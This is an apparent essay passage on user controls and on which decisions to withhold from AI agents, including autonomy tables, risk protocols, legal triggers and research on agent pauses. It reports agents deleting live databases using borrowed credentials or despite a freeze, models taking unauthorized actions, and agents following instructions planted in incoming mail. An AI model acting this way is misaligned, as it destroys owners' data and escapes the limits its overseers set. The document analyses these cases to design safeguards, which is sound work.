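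There were good reasons for the router. Most people didn't know that the models differed, and many who did couldn't tell which one suited their question. Shortly after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that reasoning use had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among paid Plus subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*.

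But users complained that they couldn't see how the router chose a model, that it didn't always pick the most capable one, and that GPT-4o, which they liked, had disappeared without warning. Some suspected the router of sending expensive questions to cheap models. The Decoder reported that OpenAI soon added manual "Fast" and "Thinking" modes alongside the automatic one and brought GPT-4o back for paying users. Altman still expected most people to prefer "Auto".

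On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching to reasoning for free users and subscribers to Go, a cheaper plan. GPT-5.2 Instant, the fast model, now answered unless the user selected "Thinking" from a menu. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* quotes the reason given in the release note, "To maximize choice". Automatic switching remained for subscribers to Plus and the more expensive Pro plan.

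User choice is a weak explanation for the change. According to the release note, free users could "still" choose reasoning, which implies that they already could, so the change removed the automatic option and added no manual one. OpenAI also told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. According to a person familiar with the matter, the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. It also sent more questions to expensive models while OpenAI was losing a lot of money. These reasons are compatible, since a slow answer can both annoy the user and cost the company more.

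The manual option does poorly on the four tests. Free users have to open a menu to find it, and Gizmodo presumed that they would have to select it again on every visit. Everyone else gets the fast model by default. The best guide to how many free users will choose reasoning is the period before the router, when fewer than 1% did. If use returned to that level, it would fall by more than six-sevenths.

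People who had waited minutes for an answer to a simple question probably gained from the change, as did people who had stopped using ChatGPT because of the delays. OpenAI saved money and may have kept more daily users. People with hard questions probably lost out if they didn't know they could switch to a better model in a few taps. Neither Altman's figures nor the release note shows how often the slower answer was better, so it is unclear whether more people gained or lost. OpenAI could have found out by leaving the router on for a random sample of free users, then comparing them with other free users on the accuracy of the answers they got and how often they came back.

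The change also removed a safeguard. The router had been sending messages that showed signs of psychological distress to models that handled them better. OpenAI justified ending this partly by citing GPT-5.2 Instant's better scores on safety benchmarks. Showing that nothing was lost would require comparing GPT-5.2 Instant, on these kinds of conversation, with the models that would otherwise have received the messages, not just with earlier fast models.

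A menu is a particularly poor fallback for people in distress, because someone in a crisis is unlikely to think about which model is answering, and almost nobody would switch by hand. OpenAI could have stopped routing hard questions to the slower model and kept routing messages from people in distress, much as Google blocked only some of its predictions. Few messages would have been routed, and their senders would have had more reason to wait.

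OpenAI said it might bring the router back for free users once the technology improved. This would make sense if the main problem was delay, because a faster reasoning model would remove that delay. Bringing it back would help people less if they disliked having a hidden program choose for them. They would need to see which model had answered and be able to overrule the router permanently.

### One switch for every AI feature

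In 2026, Firefox gave users a single switch to turn off all its AI features, including translation and suggested names for tab groups. Mozilla's *Old habits die hard* describes the switch, "Block AI Enhancements", as part of a settings panel where users can also control each feature separately. Updates don't reset these choices.

As Mozilla describes it, the switch does well on three of the tests because it is in one place, has a clear label, and persists. Users can also check that it works more easily than they can with a feedback button, because they can see whether a feature is gone. People who never open the settings keep the features, so the default still favours AI.

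Mozilla contrasts this with Microsoft, which installed its Copilot app without asking on Windows computers that ran its office software, and later withdrew Copilot from Photos, Notepad and other programs. Mozilla's browser competes with Microsoft's, so Mozilla has an interest in the comparison. It also doesn't report how many people use its own switch. But the design shows that a company can offer users a lasting choice without a court order.

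A single switch suits people who object to AI features in general. It would not have helped ChatGPT users much, because they wanted quick answers to some questions and careful answers to others. The more a preference varies from case to case, the more work a manual control creates, and the stronger the case for letting a model choose first and the user correct it.

### Who does the work, and who gets the blame

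Many critics see controls as a way for companies to pass a problem to their users. Users have to learn that a setting exists, find it and maintain it, and the company can blame those who don't. This is hardest to defend when the users are children. Chapman and Steinberg cite an admission in an internal TikTok document that minors lack the "executive function" to control their screen time, yet the company relied largely on tools that minors had to manage themselves.

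A control also prevents little harm if few people use it. In a survey of Instagram users in nine countries, nearly 20% said they had trouble controlling their time on the app. If a similar share of teenagers had this problem, and all of the 0.4% who turned on "Take a Break" were among them, the tool would have reached only about 2% of the teenagers it was meant for. Controls don't protect third parties either. Someone who leaves the profiled feed sees fewer provocative posts, but their neighbours keep sharing them.

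Regulators have begun to examine a product's design as well as its settings. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) names infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system. Fabbri describes similar preliminary findings against Meta in July 2026.

Social Media Today objects to controls on the grounds that people say they want to customise their feeds but in practice want convenience. This is probably true of many users. It is a reason to choose defaults carefully, since most people will keep them, but it doesn't justify withholding the choice from users who do want to customise their feeds.

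A control can be valuable even if few people use it. If 1% of ten million users switch to another feed, 100,000 people get something they wanted, and the other 9.9 million lose nothing. Those who switch may be the people with the most to gain, such as someone recovering from an eating disorder whose feed keeps showing diet posts. The Dutch courts treated the choice as part of users' freedom to gather information, which doesn't depend on how many people exercise it. They did not ask how many would use the other feed.

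These arguments support different remedies for different harms. If most people affected by a feature would turn it off once they understood it, the owner should turn it off by default and let the others turn it on. If people want different things, a control works better than any single default, but the owner should not count the harm as solved for people who never use the control. If a feature harms someone other than the person who has the control, such as the friend whom the photo app leaves out, the owner has to change the product.

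The owner can ask users what they want when their wishes differ and most of them never open the settings. Australia's draft Digital Duty of Care bill would make platforms prompt users to turn ranking off, so they would not have to find the option themselves. If the question takes ten seconds to answer, ten million users would spend about 28,000 hours on it. That is reasonable once, but asking at every visit would bring back the choice fatigue that the Dutch court objected to. The wording also matters, because a platform can phrase the question so that one answer sounds foolish.

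## Which decisions to take away from an AI agent

A single instruction to an AI agent can lead to dozens of choices, whereas a setting gives the user only one. Suppose a company gives its employees an agent that reads their mail and books and pays for their travel. An employee writes "book my trip to the Lisbon meeting". The agent has to find the right meeting, work out the dates, pick a flight and a hotel, fill in the traveller's details and pay. Several of these are decision points, steps at which more than one action is acceptable and the choice matters to someone.

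Errors carry forward from one step to the next. If the agent takes the date from an out-of-date message, the flight, the hotel and the payment will all be wrong but consistent with one another, so comparing the hotel booking with the flight would not reveal the error.

An agent can also do something that nobody intended when they gave the instruction. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case from April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. A coding agent working in a test environment had a problem with its login details. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database.

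### Withdrawing one type of action

PocketOS could have kept using the agent to write code but blocked it from deleting storage. In general, it makes sense to withdraw a type of action from an agent, and withdrawing even one type can prevent many mistakes. Suppose booking a trip takes 40 decisions. The agent gets 39 of them right 99.9% of the time, but chooses the right airport only 75% of the time. If the errors are independent and the agent never corrects one, 28% of trips contain a mistake. If an employee picks the airport instead and is right 98% of the time, the figure falls to 6%, and the agent still makes the other 39 decisions.

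Real agents can be this uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well coding agents do the work that the company's researchers give them. OpenAI estimated that between 1 August and 18 October the agents succeeded without human help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs and serves finished models (reported in EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls such a profile "jagged" and argues that developers should measure it.

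The choice of which job to take away from the agent should depend on the consequences of failure as well as on these figures. Broken code often fails as soon as an engineer tests it, so it may waste an hour of the engineer's time. If the agent misses a problem in a training run, the run can use up days of computing before anyone notices. It could therefore be reasonable to let the agent keep trying the job it fails 75% of the time and to have a person double-check the one it fails 21% of the time.

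Success rates also go out of date quickly. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share that OpenAI's agents completed unaided rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so better models may not explain the whole rise. But an owner who withdrew an action in March because the agent was bad at it should have tested it again by October. A better model matters less if the owner withdrew the action because nobody could undo it, since errors would be rarer but no easier to undo.

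### Five properties of an action

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes using five properties to decide how much freedom an agent should have with each action. The paper is about software security, where AI models now write code, defend it and attack it to find its weaknesses, but the properties apply to most agents.

The consequence of an action is how much harm it does if it is wrong. Its reversibility is whether someone can undo it, how quickly, and with how much money and effort. Ghanem considers reversibility the most important of the five factors, because an error that people can undo only takes time, money and effort to fix. Time pressure is how the time available compares with the time a competent person would need to review the action. When there isn't enough time, requiring approval isn't a real option, and the owner has to either let the agent act within limits or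 not automate the action.

Exposure to hostile input is how much an attacker can influence what the agent reads. An agent that reads mail is highly exposed, because anyone can send it a message containing instructions, which it may follow as if they came from its user.

The remaining property is whether an independent check exists, meaning something other than the agent that can tell whether the action is right. A second AI model may not qualify. Models with similar training tend to make similar mistakes, so the second model may miss exactly the errors that the first one makes. Ghanem measures this with the ratio

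$$\rho=\frac{\text{share of the agent's own errors that the checker misses}}{\text{share of independently planted errors that it misses}}.$$

If the check is independent, $\rho$ is 1. Suppose the travel agent gets 5% of bookings wrong and a checking model misses 10% of planted errors. An owner who assumed independence would expect 50 wrong bookings in every 10,000 to slip through. But if the checker misses 40% of the agent's own errors, $\rho$ is 4 and 200 slip through. Using models from several companies only partly helps. Ghanem cites a test with twelve models in which a majority vote among five achieved less than half the improvement that independent errors would have allowed. A simple program that compares the booking with the calendar would share none of the model's tendencies, though it can catch only the errors someone wrote it to catch.

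Ghanem's rule uses the five properties to limit how much freedom an agent may have with an action. He also includes a fully manual level, which the table leaves out.

| Most freedom allowed | What happens | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | The agent acts, and people hear about it afterwards or not at all | Low consequence, fast automatic undo, a strong independent check and low exposure |
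| Bounded autonomy | The agent acts within preset limits, while a person can halt it and reviews a sample afterwards | No time for review, and either easy undo or a strong check; or all but one of the conditions for full autonomy |
| Approval | The agent prepares the action and carries it out if a person approves | High consequence or hard to undo, with enough time for an informed review |
| Advice | The agent makes a proposal, and a person decides and acts | A weak check, combined with high consequence or high exposure |
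| None | People always decide | Changes to the agent's goals, limits or model, and switching off a safeguard |

Under this rule, very similar actions can call for different levels of autonomy. Ghanem would let an agent attack an isolated copy of a system under bounded autonomy, but would require approval for each attack on the live system. He therefore thinks it is pointless to ask whether a testing agent as a whole should be autonomous.

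Ghanem's rule doesn't say whether bounded autonomy or approval should apply to an action that is hard to undo but minor, well checked and unexposed, which meets the conditions for both. He also leaves each organisation to define "high" and "low", so two companies could follow the rule and treat the same payment differently. He reports no experiment, so nobody has shown that organisations using the rule have fewer accidents.

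Choosing the stricter level whenever there is doubt is not always safer, because people who approve hundreds of correct actions a day tend to stop reading them. Ghanem offers a hypothesis for others to test: at high volume, reviewing a sample of well-bounded actions would catch more errors than approving every one. If he is right, an owner who requires approval for everything makes the important approvals less reliable.

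### When the right answer is a preference

Twitter's photo cropper suggests a sixth property, which is whether the right decision depends on what the affected person wants. Cropping a photo usually had minor consequences, but Twitter could not learn what the poster wanted to show by making better predictions.

An owner can test whether to take a decision away from an agent by imagining two careful people with the same information but different tastes. They would agree on whether a flight lands before the meeting starts, but they might disagree on whether saving £60 is worth getting up at four in the morning. The agent can decide the first question and have a program check the answer, but only the traveller can check an answer to the second.

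The agent doesn't have to ask about everything. A traveller who always wants an aisle seat can say so once, and the preference becomes a fixed rule. If the preference changes from trip to trip but a wrong guess is easy to correct, the agent can choose first and let the traveller change it. Taking the decision away from the agent makes the most sense when the preference varies and a wrong guess is hard or impossible to correct.

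An agent's decision may affect people other than the user. If the agent moves a meeting to suit the user's flight, the user's approval doesn't mean the other people invited want the change.

*Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026) provides some evidence that people value control separately from accuracy. In the study, 53 participants tried three versions of a system that recognises a pill and records that the user has taken it. One version required confirmation before recording, another recorded automatically with an undo button, and the third did everything by itself. All three used the same recognition process. Participants found the fully automatic version less interruptive but rated it lower on autonomy, trust, dignity and satisfaction. They preferred a system that saved them routine effort and still let them correct it.

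These ratings of a prototype show what people want rather than which version is safest, since they don't measure medication errors. In interviews, 11 older adults also differed clearly from one another, partly because some were more worried about privacy and some were more confident with technology. An owner who sets one level for everyone will therefore get it wrong for some users.

### The Santander protocol

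Ghanem's properties describe single actions, while *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) covers whole jobs and the processes they belong to. The researchers, who work at the AI lab of the Spanish bank Santander, argue that companies count the savings from automation but overlook slower losses. Their protocol scores a job from 0 to 1 on each of four risks and passes it through a series of gates, stopping at the first failure.

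| Gate | What it measures | Passes if | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Net benefit of automating | At least 15% | Keep the person |
| 2 | Loss of know-how that staff have never written down | Below 0.70 | Keep the person |
| 3 | Loss of the ability to cope when systems fail | Below 0.70 | Keep the person |
| 4 | Regulatory exposure | Below 0.70 | AI acts, a person supervises |
| 5 | Loss of trust among customers and staff | Below 0.70 | AI assists, a person decides |
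| Final check | Weighted average of the four risks | Below 0.60 | AI acts, a person supervises |

The final check weights know-how and regulation at 0.30 each, resilience at 0.25 and trust at 0.15. Its threshold is lower than the others to catch jobs with several moderate risks. A job that scored 0.65 on all four would pass every gate, but its weighted average, also 0.65, would fail the final check.

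One of the examples is a job approving loans in the UK. Its regulatory exposure is

$$0.4\times1.000+0.4\times0.913+0.2\times0.400\approx0.85.$$

The first number measures the seriousness of the decision and is at its maximum because the job involves customers, credit and sensitive data. The second reflects the legal setting, which includes three auditing bodies, a requirement for human involvement and past sanctions. The third is the cost of bringing people back later, €200,000 out of a maximum of €500,000. A score of 0.85 fails Gate 4, so the AI may process loans under human supervision.

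Removing the legal requirement for human involvement from the formula changes the second number to about 0.51 and the total to 0.68, which passes. For this job, then, Gate 4 mostly repeats what the law already requires. It may also require too little, because supervision lets the AI's decision go ahead unless someone steps in, which would not be enough if the law required a person to make the decision.

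Rodríguez Arias and colleagues also measure how automation accumulates, since a company can automate a process one harmless step at a time until nobody knows how to run it. Their measure is the share of working time that falls in automated steps,

$$D=\frac{\sum_i w_i a_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $w_i$ is the time that step $i$ takes and $a_i$ is 1 if it is automated and 0 if not. A warning appears when $D$ reaches 0.80, unless regulation requires human involvement in at least one of the steps. In their example, a loan passes through five equally long steps. If all five are automated, $D$ is 1 and the warning appears. If the law requires human involvement in assessing the borrower, $D$ is 0.80 and there is no warning. The exception seems too generous, because a legal requirement at one step doesn't show that staff could take over the other four. It is also too narrow, since a company that kept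 a person at the same step by choice would still get the warning.

The numbers deserve caution because the lab set the weights by internal consensus in early 2026, not from data on what happened after companies automated jobs. The weights are not Santander's official policy, and the cases are stylised profiles, not records of real jobs. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues are comparing the protocol with past decisions but have no results yet, and they haven't tested whether two analysts would give the same job the same scores.

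Some of the scoring also looks wrong. As written, it rates a job in which staff spot new kinds of threat as less risky to automate than one in which they don't, even though automating the first would lose that skill. An owner should probably not trust the difference between scores of 0.68 and 0.72. The requirement that a named person sign every change to a threshold or weight is more useful, because it stops a manager from quietly moving the threshold after seeing a score.

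### Two firms that narrowed an agent's authority

In 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database during a publicised trial, even though the user had declared a freeze on changes. Ghanem recounts that Replit's chief executive said this "should never be possible". The company then began automatically separating development data from live data, made it easier for users to restore earlier versions, and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

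Replit took away the agent's route from development work to live data and made errors easier to undo, rather than withdrawing the agent or relying on firmer instructions to obey a freeze. Separating the data protects everyone by default, while the planning mode helps only those who turn it on. The user recovered the data from a snapshot, which supports Ghanem's view that reversibility mattered more than the instruction. He gives no figures for how often agents deleted data before or after the changes.

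Amazon's case is more disputed. In December 2025, part of AWS, its cloud computing business, was down for 13 hours, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The Financial Times reported that engineers had been using Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, and that it had deleted a production environment, the live system that a service runs on. TechTarget notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. Amazon said the outage affected only one service, which customers use to examine their cloud costs, and rejected the newspaper's claim of a second incident.

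The newspaper and Amazon disagree about the cause. According to The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's account, AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and the engineers didn't need the second person's approval that is normally required. Amazon blamed a role with misconfigured permissions and said the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It added that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting.

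Amazon then required a colleague's review for access to production. According to The Decoder, this fits poorly with the claim of user error, but a firm might add the same review after a purely human mistake. The change would help whether the user or Kiro was at fault, because it stops one engineer from changing a live system alone, with or without an agent. It therefore narrowed the authority of engineers as well as Kiro's.

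Firms sometimes pause training rather than withdraw a single type of action. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes incidents in which Anthropic's models were tested without their normal cybersecurity safeguards. In one, an outside company's misconfigured test environment gave the model internet access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI also paused some training in the summer of 2026 over safety and security concerns. A broad pause makes sense until the owner knows which actions are dangerous. After that, keeping everything switched off gives up useful work for little extra safety.

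### Triggers to write down in advance

Amazon's dispute with the Financial Times shows why an owner should decide beforehand what will lead them to take a decision away from an agent. After a failure, people argue about whether to blame the model, the user or the settings, and the agent may carry on in the meantime. The trigger should therefore be something that anyone can observe. For example, an owner could use "a live system went down after a change that only one person approved", which would apply whoever was at fault.

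The percentages in the table are examples, and each owner would have to choose their own.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| An action is irreversible and has no independent check | Require a person's approval before the agent first takes it |
| The same fault returns after a fix | Remove that type of action |
| The agent uses a password or permission from outside its task | Revoke the access and remove the actions it made possible |
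| Reviewers catch fewer than 80% of planted errors | Stop counting their approval as a check, and set the level again |
| The owner changes the model that acts or the one that checks | Treat the check as unproven until someone has measured it again |
| Users reverse more than a tenth of one type of decision | Let users make that decision |

A team can apply the first trigger before an agent has failed. PocketOS and Replit could both have done so, because it was clear before their agents deleted anything that deleting a database could be permanent.

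The condition "the same fault returns" needs a minimum number of errors, unless the harm is so serious that one recurrence is enough. Suppose the agent entered the wrong passport details in 1% of bookings, and a fix should have reduced this to 0.2%. If the fix worked, the next 500 bookings will contain one such error on average, with a 2% chance of four or more. If the fix did nothing, they will contain five on average, with a 73% chance of four or more. Four errors in 500 bookings is therefore a reasonable trigger for withdrawing the action. A trigger of two would catch more failed fixes, but the owner would also withdraw the action after about a quarter of successful ones.

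False alarms add up across triggers. If an owner has 20 triggers, each with a 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about one in three, even if every fix worked. For minor and reversible harms, the owner should therefore respond to a trigger by comparing costs, as with the parcels, and the agent can keep acting while engineers repair it. For severe or permanent harms, it is better to remove the action first and compare costs afterwards.

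Triggers for single actions can also miss harm caused by a combination of actions. Reading a confidential message is harmless, and so is searching the web, but an agent that pastes the message into a search has leaked it. The owner needs some triggers for sequences, such as any outside action that uses text from a confidential message.

### Legal triggers

The law can require an owner to take a decision away from an agent. Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision, such as a loan refusal, that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person express their view,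 contest the decision and have a human step in. If an agent is about to start making such decisions and no exception applies, the owner has to give those decisions to a person with real power to decide. The *SCHUFA* case showed that a score can itself count as the decision, so adding a clerk at the end may not be enough.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output and to stop the system. As Ghanem points out, they must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Article 14 requires that removing a decision be possible, though it doesn't require anyone to remove one. An agent in a high-risk job that nobody can interrupt would not comply. The Act originally set August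 2026 as the start date for most of these systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, so owners should confirm which date applies.

The most direct rule is a US federal one, M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers AI that federal agencies use as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety, which it calls high-impact AI. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices, including testing before use, continuing monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. They must safely stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. Missing safeguards are therefore enough reason to stop using a system, even if no one has proved harm. The rule doesn't bind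 private companies, but they could adopt the same principle for their own agents.

Booking a hotel is unlikely to trigger any of these. That could change if the company also let its travel agent reject expense claims, since an employee who can't get back £900 spent on a work trip may be able to argue that the decision affects them significantly.

### One agent, action by action

The company with the travel agent can now go through what the agent does and decide each action separately.

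| Action | Main considerations | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Sort and summarise mail | Easy to undo, but anyone can send a message | The agent, with no power to delete |
| Send a reply outside the company | Permanent, hard to check, and a hostile message may have shaped it | The employee, starting from the agent's draft |
| Search for flights and hotels | Commits nobody to anything | The agent, with no confidential text in its searches |
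| Choose between suitable flights | Depends on the traveller's preferences | The employee, or a rule the employee has set |
| Reserve a room with free cancellation | Easy to undo, and a program can check the dates and price | The agent, within a budget |
| Buy a non-refundable ticket | Expensive and hard to undo, but can wait an hour | The employee approves |
| Pay a known hotel the agreed price | Hard to undo, but small and easy to check | The agent, up to a spending cap |
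| Pay a new account | A possible fraud, and hard to undo | The employee, after confirming the details by phone |
| Raise the spending cap | Changes the agent's own limits | A manager |

Under Ghanem's rule, paying a known hotel fits both bounded autonomy and approval. Leaving it with the agent seems reasonable, because a program can confirm that the hotel, dates and amount match a booking the employee has already seen, and another approval request would give employees one more message to click through. Without such a program, the payment would be irreversible and unchecked, so the first trigger in the earlier list would require approval.

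The company should also consider what the agent has read before it acts. An agent that has just read a stranger's message may follow instructions in it when filling in a payment form, even if attackers can't reach the form themselves. The company could require approval for every payment that follows such a message. Alternatively, it could have payments made by a separate program that sees only the booking record, which would let small payments stay automatic.

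Employees keep the decisions that are hardest to reverse and those that depend on their preferences. How the agent should stop and ask them is a design question. The agent still does most of the work. Suppose booking a trip by hand takes 55 minutes, including 3 to choose the flight and 5 to buy the ticket. If the employee does only those two steps, 85% of the time is automated. Santander's measure would produce a warning, because no regulation requires a person at any step. The measure counts minutes, so it gives the purchase little weight even though a mistake there could be the most expensive. But it does identify a real weakness, since employees may be stranded if the agent stops working during a trip. The company can address this by keeping an account that employees can use to book for themselves.

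## Where an agent should pause and let the user choose

In the travel example, employees choose their own flights, so the agent has to stop partway through a booking and ask which one they want. The pause takes one decision away from the agent, gives it to the user, and leaves the rest of the task automated. An agent that pauses too rarely makes choices for people who may never learn there was anything to choose, but too many pauses waste their time, and they may stop reading the questions.

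### Choices that users never saw

*Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied how people who are blind or have low vision use agents. Many of them browse with a screen reader, which reads a page aloud one item at a time, so they can't glance at what an agent is doing. Four people spent a week giving an agent everyday jobs such as shopping and scheduling meetings, and made 638 requests. The agent reported completing 484 of the 576 requests that remained after the researchers excluded greetings, general questions and impossible requests.

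The agent did 189 of these correctly and made plain mistakes in 113. The other 182 depended on user preferences that nobody had asked about. In 107 of those, the user's request was incomplete or vague, such as by giving no travel date, and the agent often left the field empty or kept the default value. In the other 75, several options fitted the request and the agent picked one. A more capable agent would make fewer plain mistakes, but it could still only guess at these preferences, perhaps from past purchases.

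In 95% of the ambiguous cases discussed in follow-up interviews, the participants had not realised that they had other options. This figure is rough, because the interviews covered only about a dozen ambiguous tasks. But it suggests that complaints would badly undercount this kind of error, as they would with Gmail's blocked pronouns.

Removing the agent would have returned every choice to participants, but they would have finished fewer tasks and taken longer. In the interviews, they completed 40% of tasks with the agent, at about 42 seconds each, and 25% with only a screen reader, at about 217 seconds each.

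### How Morae decides when to pause

One participant asked for the cheapest sparkling water on a shop's website. Several cost the same, and the agent chose one without mentioning that others had different flavours or better ratings. Peng and colleagues built an agent called Morae to pause at points like this. At each step, its model estimates whether the request is ambiguous ($A=1$ if so) and whether it has collected enough information for the user to choose ($I=1$ if so). Its next move is then

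$$\begin{cases}\text{reveal the options} & \text{if it has not yet done so}\\ \text{continue} & \text{if } A=0\\ \text{gather more details} & \text{if } A=1 \text{ and } I=0\\ \text{pause and ask} & \text{if } A=1 \text{ and } I=1.\end{cases}$$

For the sparkling water, Morae first searches for the product and sorts the results by price, because the tie isn't visible until then. The model generates questions, such as whether more than one product fits the request, and answers each with yes, no, impossible to tell or not important. A single yes sets $A$ to 1. If Morae has recorded the prices but not the flavours, it collects the flavours before pausing. It then presents the waters and their differences in a short form that works with a screen reader, and continues with the one the user picks.

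Simpler versions of the procedure did much worse in tests. When Peng and colleagues just instructed the agent to pause whenever the user's preference was unclear, it made only 19% of the necessary pauses. When the model generated its questions once, at the start of the task, it had only the request and the first page to work from, and 30% of its pauses were correct, compared with 60% for the full procedure.

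### Two tests of Morae

Peng and colleagues compared Morae with Operator, an agent that OpenAI had trained to use websites, on 256 tasks from the field study. Half of the tasks needed a pause, and an agent succeeded on those only if it stopped at exactly the step the researchers had marked. In a second test, ten other blind or low-vision people tried nine tasks with each agent.

| Measure | Morae | Operator |
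|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks that needed a pause | 65.6% | 50.8% |
| Success on tasks that needed none | 44.8% | 55.5% |
| Choices that matched the user's preferences, per person | 4.03 | 2.98 |
| Tasks completed, per person | 5.5 | 3.9 |
| Average time | 129 seconds | 87 seconds |

Morae did better on tasks that needed a pause and worse on the rest, so the comparison depends on the mix. If a share $x$ of tasks needs a pause, Morae succeeds more often when

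$$65.6x+44.8(1-x)>50.8x+55.5(1-x),$$

which means $x$ has to be above about 42%. The test used 50%. In the field study, 182 of the 484 requests that the agent reported completing needed a pause, or 38%, and with that mix Operator would come out about one percentage point ahead.

But this score counts an unnecessary question, which the user can answer in a few seconds, as the same failure as buying the wrong thing without asking. An owner who considers a wrong purchase much worse could reasonably prefer Morae even at 38%.

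The ten users got more of what they wanted with Morae than with Operator, but took about 50% longer. If the average times include failed attempts, the time spent per completed task was nearly the same, at about 212 seconds with Morae and 200 with Operator. All ten preferred Morae. One was comfortable letting the agent continue alone but thought other blind users might want more pauses. This user suggested letting people set how often the agent pauses, although most would probably keep the default.

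Both groups of users were small, and Morae ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI has long since surpassed. The results show that well-timed pauses can help, but they are weak evidence of how often today's agents fail to pause when they should.

### Newer agents still guess

Two tests from 2026 suggest that later models have the same problem. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tests agents that use websites while receiving images from the user's point of view. In 28 of its tasks, the agent may need to ask which item the user means. Four models ended up with the right item in 78 of 112 attempts. Reviewers checked 64 successes from three of the models and found that in 55, the agent had chosen while at least two items still fitted the request. The agents often guessed correctly, which is an argument for fewer pauses. But a test that checks only the final item scores a lucky guess the same as a well-placed question,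 so an owner who relies on it won't learn whether the agent asks.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gives coding agents incomplete instructions and scores their questions with

$$F=\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of the agent's questions that address a real gap and $R$ is the share of the real gaps it asks about. An agent that asked 100 questions to cover ten gaps would have $R=1$ but $P=0.1$, and would score only 0.18. No leading model recovered more than a fraction of the performance it had shown with complete instructions. Some were confident in wrong beliefs, while others noticed that they were uncertain and made the error anyway.

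Training a smaller model on a version of this score improved its questions and its results, including on kinds of task it wasn't trained on. Retraining can therefore improve an agent's judgement about when to ask, but the user still has to supply the answer.

### Checkpoints, escalation and permission limits

Morae's pauses depend on its model noticing an ambiguity. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, call this escalation and distinguish it from a checkpoint, which stops the agent at a fixed step regardless of what it has produced. They also describe ways to limit what an agent can do, such as withholding a tool, restricting the files or records a tool can access, or having the agent write drafts that take effect only when someone confirms them.

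| Method | When the agent stops | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | At a fixed step, every time | A choice that arises in every task | Many stops may be unnecessary |
| Escalation | When it judges that it needs a person | Ambiguities that nobody can predict | It may not notice the ambiguity |
| Permission limit | When it tries something outside the limit | Actions the task should never need | It can block useful work, and it doesn't reveal preferences within the limit |

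The methods work well together. Morae missed 30% of the necessary pauses, so a shop could add a checkpoint before payment that shows the water the agent chose beside the alternatives. A spending limit would stop the agent from ordering a hundred bottles, but would not help it choose a flavour.

Safin and Balta describe a public body whose agent sorts incoming documents and emails them to the right department. An early design had an expert approve every email. As the agent's accuracy improved, the body dropped this checkpoint and sent only low-confidence cases to an expert. That makes sense for a question with a right answer, especially since a department that receives the wrong document can notice the error. Safin and Balta give no error rates for before or after the change. Their other example is a tool that matches projects with public funding. Applicants always check its summary of their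 project before the search begins. The checkpoint suits this case because the applicant knows the project best.

*DroidRetriever* (Bian, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a method between these two. Its phone agent stops when it detects a private or high-risk screen, such as a login, and makes the phone vibrate. The user deals with the screen and hands control back. The designers choose the kinds of screen in advance, but a model has to recognise them.

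A checkpoint can also save time by catching mistakes early. Suppose a task has ten steps and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time, but everything after its first mistake is wasted. If the user checks only at the end, the agent must redo 4.1 steps on average, ignoring any new mistakes it makes while redoing them. An extra check halfway through cuts this to 2.6. If the agent is right 99% of the time, the extra check saves only about a quarter of a step and is probably not worth the interruption.

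*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a fuller model that includes the time people need to check the work, find the first error and have the agent redo it. In a test, 48 people supervised simulated agents that made predetermined mistakes. Tasks took 13.5% less time with the model's checkpoints than with checking only at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred the checkpoints.

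This method assumes that each result is clearly right or wrong, so it would remove most checkpoints as agents became more accurate. In an earlier trial, Zhou and colleagues saw that this assumption does not always hold. An agent chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links, and participants could not say whether this was an error. An owner who places pauses only where they save time will therefore miss choices like this one, however accurate the agent becomes.

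Escalation gets harder when one person supervises many agents, because each question delays the answers to the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a manager whose agents each handle a different purchase. If an agent has finished everything else but still lacks a piece of information, it should count its failed searches to decide whether to keep searching or ask the manager. An agent with other work left may need to ask sooner, presumably because it can keep working while it waits.

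### Approving without reading

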